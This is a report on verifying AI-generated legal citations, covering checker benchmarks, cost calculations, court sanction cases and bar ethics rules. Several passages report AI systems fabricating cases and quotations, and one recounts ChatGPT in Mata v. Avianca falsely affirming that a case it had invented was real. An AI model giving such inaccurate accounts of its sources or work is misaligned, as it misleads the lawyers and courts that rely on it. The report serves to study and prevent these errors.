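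Gemini 3 Flash was right on 97% of the claims, and six of the seven models reached at least 90%. Gemini may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to prepare the test material. Overall, the models wrongly marked as supported 4.3% of the claims that the source contradicted and 15.4% of the claims about something the source didn't mention. Llama 3.3 accepted almost half of the claims about something unmentioned.

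The hardest claims were what Demir and Canbaz call phantom citations, which are claims that the decision discusses a relevant precedent when it never mentions it. Average accuracy on them was 72%. The decision itself is real in PARCEL, so looking up its reference would not reveal the error. Among the contradicted claims, the hardest were those that confused the majority with a dissent, at 86% accuracy.

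Models sometimes marked a claim as supported because it was true in general. For example, one decision upholds a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offence. The claim describes the case as one about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured, which is what the section covers. Most models marked it as supported, but PARCEL counts this as an error because that description is not in the decision. Many lawyers would agree with the models here, so PARCEL's strict labels probably exaggerate the problem a little. But the same habit would be harmful if a brief attributed a well-known rule to a case that never stated it.

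Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, while 290 were misjudged by at least three. Because different models make different mistakes, a second model can often catch what the first one missed.

### When none of the candidates is right

A research tool or checker often has to choose among several authorities, and sometimes none of them is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice when this happens, using the 5,314 test questions from CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from American opinions in which a court cites a case and states its holding. The test hides the holding, and the model picks it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

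In those passages, six general language models still picked a holding, at rates ranging from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking a model how sure it was did not help much when its answer was used without adjustment. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91% for its wrong picks.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The most cautious was Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the passages that had no right one. But it chose "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was available, compared with 4% for Gemini. Neither model is simply better, because Gemini lets more errors into the draft and Jev sends more good citations back to the lawyer.

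Accuracy treats the two mistakes as equal, though a wrong citation can end in a sanction and a needless review costs a few minutes. Demir therefore scores a system as

cost = *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. He applied this to a simple combination. The system accepts Gemini's answer only when a decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, gives the same answer, and otherwise sends the question to a person. The figures below are per 100 questions.

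| | Gemini alone | Gemini with the agreement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Needless reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Cost if *k* = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Cost if *k* = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Cost if *k* = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The rule removes 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 needless reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. Few lawyers would put the ratio that low. At *k* = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person and leaves a wrong-citation rate of about 2% or less.

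Demir acknowledges that no one has measured *k* for legal research, and it would differ between an internal memo and a Supreme Court brief. His test also removes the right holding from 31% of the passages, which may be far from the rate in practice. The method is still better than a single accuracy figure because, to use it, a firm must decide how much checking it is willing to do to avoid an error.

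### Checking later treatment

Free tools cover the sixth step least. Commercial citators employ legal editors to do it. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes Paul Hellyer's comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. He examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of the services recorded that the later case had treated the earlier one negatively. All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the pairs (15%).

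Language models cannot yet replace the editors. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested four models on Hellyer's material. They had 329 pairs of cases whose correct labels were reasonably clear, but could retrieve the later opinion from CourtListener for only 239 because of the gaps in free data. Each model read the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case and chose a label. With five broad labels, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time. With the citators' finer labels, which separate "criticized by" from "questioned by", the best was GPT-5-mini at 67.7%.

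For comparison with the first figure, a program that always chose "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, because that label was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs. The most important label is "invalidated", for a case that a later decision has overruled or reversed or has recognised as overruled. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases, even though the researchers had already found the relevant paragraphs for it. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but missing three in ten invalidated cases would be unacceptable in a citator.

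Free Law Project is building an open citator for the narrower task of deciding whether a case has been overruled. Free Law Project (2025) describes giving a model examples of overruled and other decisions, then asking it for a verdict, a confidence rating and its reasoning so that people can review the result. More than 80 volunteer legal experts helped build the citator's benchmark. In November 2026, Hicks still listed a commercial citator as the way to catch a case that is no longer good law.

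### What a clean report is worth

How far a lawyer can rely on a checker depends partly on how many false citations the draft contains. Suppose that 5 of a draft's 100 citations are false, and that a checker flags 90% of false citations (its recall) and 10% of good ones (its false-alarm rate). On average, it flags 4.5 false citations and 9.5 good ones. So only 32% of its flags are correct (its precision), although it classifies 90% of all the citations correctly.

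The table applies the same calculation to Verma's measured rates for court opinions. It assumes a draft with 100 citations, five of which give the wrong page.

| Checker | Real errors flagged | Good citations flagged | Precision | Errors left among unflagged citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (90% recall, 10% false alarms) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% | 0.5 of 86 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 3.0 | 12.4 | 19% | 2.0 of 85 |
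| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 32% | 3.2 of 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stricter instructions | 3.9 | 34.6 | 10% | 1.1 of 62 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the same precision as the hypothetical checker but misses six times as many errors. A lawyer therefore can't judge from precision alone how likely an unflagged citation is to be correct. Each citation has a 5% chance of being wrong before the check, and one that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't flag still has a 3.4% chance, which hardly justifies not reading the cited page.

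The precision figures from LePhantomCite would also be lower in an ordinary draft, because about a quarter of the test's citations contain errors. If recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same in a draft where 5% of citations were wrong, about one in ten flags from GPT-5's agent would be correct, and about one in three from Claude Code. These estimates are rough because the test counts flagged pieces of text, not whole citations. The 5% is an assumption, and GPT-5.1's rate of fabricated citations was higher than that even without counting other errors.

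The hypothetical checker would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching all five false citations, so about four such drafts in ten would still contain at least one after the lawyer had corrected everything it flagged. This assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to detect. In a real draft, the errors it misses are more likely to be wrong page numbers and misrepresented holdings than invented cases.

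A report with no flags on a long brief is suspicious. A checker with a 10% false-alarm rate would almost never get through 100 citations without flagging any, even if all were correct. The software more likely checked only whether the cases exist, or stopped partway through the brief.

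## How lawyers check AI research and why checks fail

A lawyer who researches without AI usually finds a case by reading it, so much of the checking happens during the research. An AI tool supplies the citation already attached to a sentence in the argument, so reading the case becomes a separate task that a busy lawyer can put off, delegate or forget.

### What a full check involves

A lawyer's full check follows the same steps as a software check, from looking up the reference to running a citator. The slowest step is reading enough of the opinion to be sure it supports the claim.

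In his sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance dispute, the retired federal magistrate judge Michael Wilner described how he checked a brief's citations. The court had appointed him special master, an outside official who handles part of a case. The brief, from the plaintiff's lawyers, interested him, so he opened one of the cited decisions, *National Steel Products*, on Westlaw. It did not contain a long quotation that the brief attributed to it. He then entered the citation for *Booth v. Allstate* and found nothing, so he searched California and Ninth Circuit cases for a title with both names and found none.

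The later steps take more judgement. Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026) describes a law professor's research into a subtle question about states' immunity from lawsuits. Claude confidently contradicted what he had told his students, then replied that it was not confident it could identify a Supreme Court case that squarely supported its answer. Three other AI tools gave the same answer as the professor and led him to the right authority, but he knew the authority was right only after reading the cases and checking for later negative history.

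No published measurement seems to exist of how long it takes to check a citation fully. The closest figure is Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate of 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first pass at labelling warrant. A lawyer can check a familiar landmark case much faster, while a long opinion in an unfamiliar field could take an hour. At 10 minutes each, 20 citations would take three hours and 20 minutes.

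### How much time AI saves

The best evidence on time saved comes from randomised trials with law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Daniel Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025): vLex's Vincent AI, a RAG tool, and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that the students used without a legal database. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan took part, but the legal software company Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number as 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* The students completed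 six assignments, including a client email and the analysis of a complaint. According to the trial's registration, Barry et al. (2024), *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the assignments represented a junior lawyer's normal work, and the researchers randomly assigned one of the tools or no AI.

Both tools improved the quality of students' work on four of the six assignments and saved time on nearly all of them. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports productivity gains of 34% to 140%. The students' work was also clearer and better organised, and o1-preview improved the legal analysis.

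The tools differed most in their errors. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that students using Vincent AI had about the same hallucination rate as students without AI, while students using o1-preview introduced hallucinations into their work. In *Ready for Primetime* (2025), vLex claims that Vincent AI, its own tool, produced fewer hallucinations than students working alone, but the company has an obvious interest in that claim. These comparisons cover all hallucinations, not only fabricated citations.

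The students handed in some of o1-preview's hallucinations, so they can't have checked everything. A lawyer who did would have saved less time.

According to Midwest Frontier AI, a commentator's blog, Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published a later trial in April 2026 that also used law students, about 100 in their second and third years. There does not appear to be a comparable randomised trial with practising lawyers. Lawyers might check more than students because they know their fields better and risk a sanction for a false citation, but they might check less because they have other clients waiting.

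### Whether checking cancels the saving

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, criticises the common claim that AI will greatly reduce the cost of legal practice. He hypothesises in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) that any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater cost of verification, so the net value of AI would often be negligible. According to the summary of the paper in LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, automated checking does not remove this cost, because automated systems may carry the same risks.

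Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj presents no new empirical evidence. It also argues that lawyers adopt AI because it helps with various parts of a file, so a poor result in legal research does not settle its overall value. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that checking requires little effort for low-stakes tasks but a lot for core legal work.

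A simple calculation shows when Yuvaraj's hypothesis holds:

net time saved = time saved on the draft − (number of citations × time to check each)

Suppose a brief with 20 citations takes a lawyer ten hours without AI, including reading the cases. If productivity means output per hour, a 34% gain cuts that to about seven and a half hours, and a 140% gain cuts it to just over four. The table subtracts the time needed to check every citation in full.

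| Time to check each citation | Total checking time | Net result with a 34% gain | Net result with a 140% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 52 min saved | 4 h 10 min saved |
| 10 minutes | 3 h 20 min | 48 min lost | 2 h 30 min saved |
| 20 minutes | 6 h 40 min | 4 h 8 min lost | 50 min lost |

The lawyer breaks even if checking takes about 7.6 minutes per citation with the smaller gain, or 17.5 minutes with the larger one. Both are plausible checking times, so Yuvaraj's worry is reasonable for a brief with many citations. The table is probably a little too pessimistic, since the students' times presumably included whatever checking they chose to do. But it leaves out the time needed to replace false citations, which matters if the draft has many.

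Checking time depends on the number of citations, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that checking takes longer as the tool saves more time. If the tool saved an hour on a client email with two citations, using it would be worthwhile at any of these checking times. But faster drafting does make checking a larger share of the work. Even if a tool wrote the whole brief instantly, a lawyer who spent 10 minutes checking each citation could save at most six hours and 40 minutes of the original ten hours.

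Thomson Reuters, however, calls manual verification of every AI-generated statement "unrealistic at scale" in *From trust but verify to do not trust until verified*. The company sells software that does part of the checking, but existing checkers miss too many errors to replace reading the case.

### Why lawyers skip the check

Lawyers often turn to AI when they are short of time, when they are also least likely to check its output. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) covers *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal in which a lawyer used AI to add quotations to his brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them. She had checked the sources in an earlier draft and, after a brief exchange, believed that he had verified the additions himself. The filed brief contained fictitious quotations on central points.

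The Court of Appeal ordered him to pay $1,500. It added that his plan would have been inappropriate even if the paralegal had checked the quotations, because he never intended to read the cases himself. The judges also thought he should have been suspicious of the quotations, which stated exactly the proposition he needed. He had not found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court, even though one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier. A lawyer in a hurry may not question a quotation that fits so well.

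A careless human memo often has gaps or awkward passages that make a reader look closer, but a model writes false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. The errors have also become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

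Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Most of the evidence for it comes from outside law, mainly from aviation and medicine. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Students with a usually reliable automated aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to report than students who had only the instruments.

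There is little direct evidence of automation bias in legal research. Students using o1-preview handed in work containing hallucinations, but haste would explain this as well as automation bias would. Automation bias can't explain every skipped check, because some lawyers who passed on false citations were relying on a colleague and did not know that AI was involved.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*: from one firm to another

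In *Lacey*, two law firms shared the plaintiff's case against State Farm, her insurer. Wilner's order includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers about what each did and assumed.

| Lawyer | Work on the brief | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, partner at Ellis George | Sent an outline with case citations, prepared partly with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's Gemini | His notes were accurate, and someone had checked the citations before filing |
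| Keian Vahedy, associate at K&L Gates | Wrote the draft and checked the cases he had found himself | The outline's citations were "already cite checked" |
| Ryan Keech, partner at K&L Gates | Gave general comments on the draft | The final stage would include a citation check |

Copeland was preparing for a trial scheduled to start on 14 April 2025, the day the brief was due. He did not tell the others that he had used AI. Vahedy checked his own Westlaw research. He did not check the citations Copeland had sent, because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Copeland's firm took responsibility for finalising and filing the brief, and nobody checked the outline's citations at that stage either.

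K&L Gates's AI policy blocked lawyers without special training from using tools such as CoCounsel, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The policy didn't help because the AI research came by email in a colleague's outline.

Wilner then gave the lawyers a chance to find the errors by emailing them on the afternoon of 14 April about the *National Steel* quotation and the *Booth* case. About two hours later they filed a new version that corrected those two and left about half a dozen others. Vahedy's covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included". Keech later said he had thought the problem was limited to those two and probably came from formatting and filing difficulties. But two false citations in one brief are a strong reason to check all the others, especially those from the same source. Wilner called the second filing perhaps the most egregious of the failures.

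The lawyers checked every citation only after Wilner ordered them to explain themselves. By his count, about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. He struck the plaintiff's briefs, denied her request for documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, calling the episode "a collective debacle". He wrote that he had found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and had nearly included the false material in a judicial order.

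Even the sworn corrections seem to contain mistakes. Copeland and Keech both propose a 1988 New York appeals decision as a replacement for *Booth* and cite it as 137 A.2d 401. A.2d is the *Atlantic Reporter*, which does not cover New York, so they almost certainly meant A.D.2d, the reports of New York's Appellate Division. All three lawyers also give page 477 for the corrected *National Steel* passage, which Wilner had found on page 483. These mistakes are minor, but the lawyers made them under oath, when they had every reason to be careful.

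### A platform that a lawyer thought was checking

In 2026, false citations came from State Farm's own side in a lawsuit that a homeowner in Carson, California, had brought against the insurer and others over repairs after a fire. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, had prepared motions with Irys, an AI platform for legal work. She believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check", but it was not connected, and nothing had caught the false citations.

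Her own review found seven citations to nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and invented quotations. Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, said he had not known that she used AI. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors and raised them in court on 7 August. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*, the firm apologised and submitted corrected filings. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports the judge's penalty, which was one cent below the amount that requires notice to the State Bar.

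*Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, by Brinsa, reports that Irys's current documentation describes a case search based on CourtListener and a separate function that checks whether a citation exists, is accurate and is still good law. Brinsa cautions that the documentation does not establish which version or settings Robinson used. If the functions were also separate when Robinson used Irys, she would have had to run the check herself.

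Brinsa suggests that lawyers transfer their trust in Westlaw to new products that look like legal research tools. Something similar seems to have happened in *Cassata*, a New York case over a house collapse. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a junior lawyer who used AI to write an argument, did not verify it and then falsely denied using AI. Her supervisor believed the firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. Even if the supervisor had been right, the lawyers would still have needed to check the argument, because Westlaw's own AI tool gave false or badly sourced answers to a third of the questions in the 2024 Stanford audit.

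### Which lawyers file false citations

*Lacey* involved one of the largest American firms, but most recorded incidents involve very small ones. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. She took the cases from a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, excluded another 160 in which the filer had no lawyer, and looked up the size of each firm.

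| Lawyers in the firm | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and probate. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, limited support staff, and health problems or caring responsibilities as pressures on lawyers in small offices. Solo lawyers often have nobody else to read their drafts. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, so a court's attention does not always change how a lawyer works.

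Solo lawyers and firms with up to 25 lawyers account for 90% of the incidents in the table, but this does not show that they are more careless, because small firms dominate the American legal profession. If they also filed 90% of all court papers, their rate of incidents would be the same as everyone else's. If they filed 70%, their rate would be almost four times as high. Pfefferkorn has no figure for their share of filings, so her data do not show whether their rate is higher.

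The sample also contains only incidents that someone noticed and recorded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Large firms may appear less often partly because they have more people to catch errors before filing, or because they work more in courts whose opinions are easy to find. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone, and she warns that her data became outdated almost immediately.

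The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, but we can't tell which tool is riskiest without knowing how many lawyers use each one. Westlaw's AI tools appeared in six cases and Lexis's in three, so some of these lawyers had access to a research database where they could have checked their citations.

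## What bar rules require of a lawyer who uses AI research

In *Lacey*, each lawyer assumed that someone else had checked the citations. Rules of professional conduct help determine who should have checked them. In the United States, each state's highest court usually adopts these rules, and most states base theirs on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA is a voluntary association, so its Model Rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. A client, an opponent or a judge can report a breach to the state's disciplinary authority, and penalties range from a private reprimand to loss of the licence to practise.

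Bar rules apply whether or not a court notices an error, and they cover client letters and contract advice that no judge will read. A lawyer who tells someone to abandon an appeal because of an invented case may have broken the rules without filing anything.

Each rule has a binding text, usually followed by comments that explain it. Bar committees also publish ethics opinions, which apply the rules to new situations. Comments and opinions are generally advisory, so a lawyer faces discipline for breaking the rule itself, but disciplinary authorities often interpret the rule the way the committee did.

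### Formal Opinion 512

On 29 July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The committee explained how lawyers' existing duties apply when they use these tools and proposed no new rules.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. The committee says lawyers must reasonably understand what their particular tool can and cannot do, but need not become AI experts. Relying on the tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the rule.

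The appropriate degree of checking depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A tool built for legal work, or a task such as generating ideas, may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with the tool.

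This is sensible for brainstorming, because a bad idea does little harm and the lawyer will notice it. It works less well for citations. If a tool gets 3% of its citations wrong, a lawyer who tests it on 30 citations has about a 40% chance of finding no errors (0.97³⁰), yet a brief with 20 citations from that tool has a 46% chance of containing at least one. A legal label on a tool isn't much reassurance either, because the Stanford audit found errors in commercial tools.

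Rule 1.6 protects information about the client's matter, including what a lawyer types into a research tool. The committee was especially concerned about tools that learn from their users' input, because one client's information could appear in an answer to someone else. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering such information into these tools, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. Some lawyers will respond by leaving facts out of their questions, which can make the answers worse. For example, a question about an appeal deadline may get the wrong answer if it doesn't mention that the opponent is a federal agency.

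Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients informed. They must tell a client about their use of AI if the client asks, or if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle. For routine research, whether they must mention it depends on the circumstances.

Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. They must also disclose binding authority that they know is directly against their client's position. The committee concluded that before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct misstatements, missing binding authority and misleading arguments. Although the standard of competence is flexible, lawyers therefore have little choice about checking AI research they use in a court filing.

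In the candour rule, "knowingly" means actual knowledge, though a disciplinary authority can infer it from the circumstances. A lawyer who sincerely believed that an invented case was real has probably breached the duty of competence but not of candour. Once the lawyer learns of the error, leaving it uncorrected breaches the duty of candour. In *Lacey*, an investigator would want to know what the lawyers believed about the citations they left in after the special master's email.

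Rule 1.5 allows only reasonable fees. A lawyer who charges by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering information into a tool may bill for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State Bar Association has given the same advice and also ruled out billing for time spent learning a new tool. Lawyers who bill by the hour are thus paid for checking citations, while those on a fixed fee have a financial incentive to skip the check because they keep the time saved.

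### Supervising other people's work

Opinion 512 also applies the supervision rules, which matter because several people often work on one brief. Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyer staff and outside services.

A partner may sign a brief that an associate researched with AI and that cites a case that does not exist. Rule 5.1 requires the partner to have made reasonable efforts to ensure that the associate followed the rules. The partner is responsible for the associate's own breach only if the partner ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A disciplinary authority would therefore look at what the partner did before signing. It would help if the partner had asked which tool the associate used and who had read the cases, and it would be better if the partner had opened the authorities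 on which the argument depends. The associate is also responsible. Under Rule 5.2, following a supervisor's instructions is an excuse only if the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question, and whether to read a cited case is hardly arguable. The partner also makes a separate promise to the court by signing the brief.

A firm that licenses a research tool has duties before anyone uses it. Under Opinion 512, its managers should set clear policies on AI and train lawyers and staff. The opinion also draws on earlier ABA advice about outsourcing, under which a firm should look into a vendor's credentials, security and handling of confidential information. For research tools, the firm also needs to know exactly what the product checks. Robinson, the lawyer who believed that Irys had checked her citations, needed that information. A warranty from the vendor might give the firm a claim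 for its losses, but it wouldn't move the professional duty to the vendor, even an established one. Demir notes a federal case from October 2026 in which the writer of several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The supervision rules fit local counsel less well. A lawyer who is not licensed in a state can often appear in a case there with the court's permission and a local lawyer's help. The local lawyer may file a brief that the lead firm wrote, sometimes hours before the deadline. Rule 5.1 covers lawyers in the same firm and those under a lawyer's direct supervision, and local counsel rarely supervises the lead firm. But local counsel's own duties of competence and candour still apply. Under a comment to Rule 1.1, firms that share a case should consult each other and the client on who is responsible for what. In *Lacey*, a short email settling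 who would check the outline's citations might have prevented the false filing.

### Treating the model as a non-lawyer assistant

Some bar authorities apply Rule 5.3 to the model itself, as though it were a paralegal. The rule's history gives them some support. In 2012, the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and the comments now mention services such as internet storage. In January 2024, the Florida Bar acknowledged in Opinion 24-1 that its rule refers to a person, but advised lawyers to review AI work much as they would a paralegal's. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* goes further and interprets Rule 5.3 as making lawyers responsible for supervising AI tools as non-lawyer assistants.

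Comparing AI to an inexperienced assistant is useful because lawyers already know that such an assistant needs clear instructions and close review, and that they can delegate the work but not the responsibility.

No authority can discipline a model, but bar authorities generally can't discipline a paralegal either, and a comment to Rule 5.3 gives this as a reason for lawyers to take supervision seriously. A paralegal can lose her job, however, and she usually knows which cases she has opened, so her answer is evidence when a supervisor asks whether she read one. A model without access to the case generates its answer the same way it generated the citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had made up was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

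Research agents partly close this gap, because the software can record every search the agent ran and every opinion it opened. A supervising lawyer should consult that record rather than the agent's own account of what it did. The record can be more complete than a paralegal's memory, but it can't show whether the agent understood the opinions.

A lawyer who has worked with a careful paralegal for five years can reasonably check that paralegal's work less. Past experience with a research product is a weaker reason to check less, because the product may run on a new model next month, and the new model may be worse at this task. GPT-5.1, for example, fabricated citations more often than an earlier GPT-4o release.

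Whether a model is compared to an assistant or to an instrument, such as a search engine, can affect the outcome of a complaint. If it is an assistant, a lawyer can argue that the supervision was reasonable despite the error. If it is an instrument, the research is the lawyer's own and must itself meet the standard of Rule 1.1. For citations, the instrument is the better comparison, since the lawyer can open the case directly.

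Both comparisons fit less well when AI agents act on their own. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a draft opinion in Florida would prohibit AI agents from taking depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiating claims or doing anything that requires the lawyer's own judgement. The draft gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar and sets other agents to read emails, record meetings and notify the people attending, with separate risks at each step. A bar committee is due to vote on it in the week of 7 December 2026, and final approval would probably not come before spring. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, group "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" in one guideline on supervision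 and deal with AI agents in another. This arrangement seems more accurate, since it keeps the practice of supervision without treating software as staff.

### California's proposed comment and its new statute

California has gone furthest towards an explicit duty to verify. In August 2025, its Supreme Court asked the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider writing the principles of its AI guidance into the conduct rules and to consider AI agents. The ethics committee's first proposals date from 13 March 2026 and mostly add comments to the existing rules, according to Butler (2026) in *California State Bar's proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice*.

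One amendment in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the state's candour rule. Before submitting an authority to a court, lawyers would have to check that it exists and is accurate, whether or not AI supplied it. They would also have to ensure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". This would require much more than looking up citations in a database, and the extra checking is needed. Demir cites a public tracker in which 933 of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations include a real authority cited for something it does not support.

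The committee relaxed its proposed requirements for output other than citations. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) quotes the first draft of a comment on competence, which would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. Read literally, this would have required a lawyer to verify every suggestion in a brainstorming session. The June draft calls for professional judgement about inputs and outputs in general and keeps strict verification for cited authorities, including those in letters to clients and opponents. This is close to the sliding scale of Opinion 512, except that the standard for citations is fixed.

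The proposed comment on candour did not change after the first round of public comment, but it is not in force. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the AI amendments as open for comment again until 12 January 2027. The California Supreme Court would then have to approve any changes to the rules.

The California legislature passed its own law, Senate Bill 574, by 40–0 in the Senate and 75–0 in the Assembly. According to TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026), the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the law, as summarised in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must take reasonable steps to verify its output and must correct errors in what they use, and they may not file citations that have not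 been personally verified.

| California text | What it requires for citations | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State Bar's Practical Guidance | Explains how existing duties apply to AI | Updated in May 2026; advisory |
| Proposed comment to rule 3.3 | Verify that authorities exist and are accurate, and are not misstated or out of context | Open for comments until 12 January 2027 |
| Senate Bill 574 | Reasonable steps to verify AI output; personal verification of every citation filed | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

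A late amendment to the bill affects who must do the checking. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) shows that the text changed from "the" attorney responsible for submitting a document to "an" attorney responsible. The earlier wording pointed to one lawyer, presumably the one who signs. The new wording seems to let an associate who is also responsible for the brief verify its citations for the partner, and perhaps a lead firm do so for local counsel, though no court has yet interpreted it. A paralegal's check would not be enough, because a paralegal is not an attorney. Carolino quotes lawyers at Holland & Knight, who point out that the duty also covers citations copied from an old brief or supplied by a research service.

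The ban on delegating legal practice is probably less drastic than it sounds. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes it as a ban on "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. Lawyers at Holland & Knight think AI may still help with research and drafting if the lawyer remains responsible for the judgement behind them.

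### England, Canada and Australia

Regulators in other common law countries have mostly applied existing duties to AI through guidance, as the ABA did. Some already had stricter candour rules.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, who advise clients and prepare most cases, while the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers, who specialise in court advocacy. The SRA's code forbids solicitors to mislead the court and doesn't limit the ban to knowing falsehoods. The barristers' rules forbid misleading the court "knowingly or recklessly". Citing a case without trying to check it is much easier to call reckless than a knowing lie, so an English barrister would find it harder than an American lawyer to plead an honest mistake. The SRA's code also makes solicitors accountable for work done through people they supervise.

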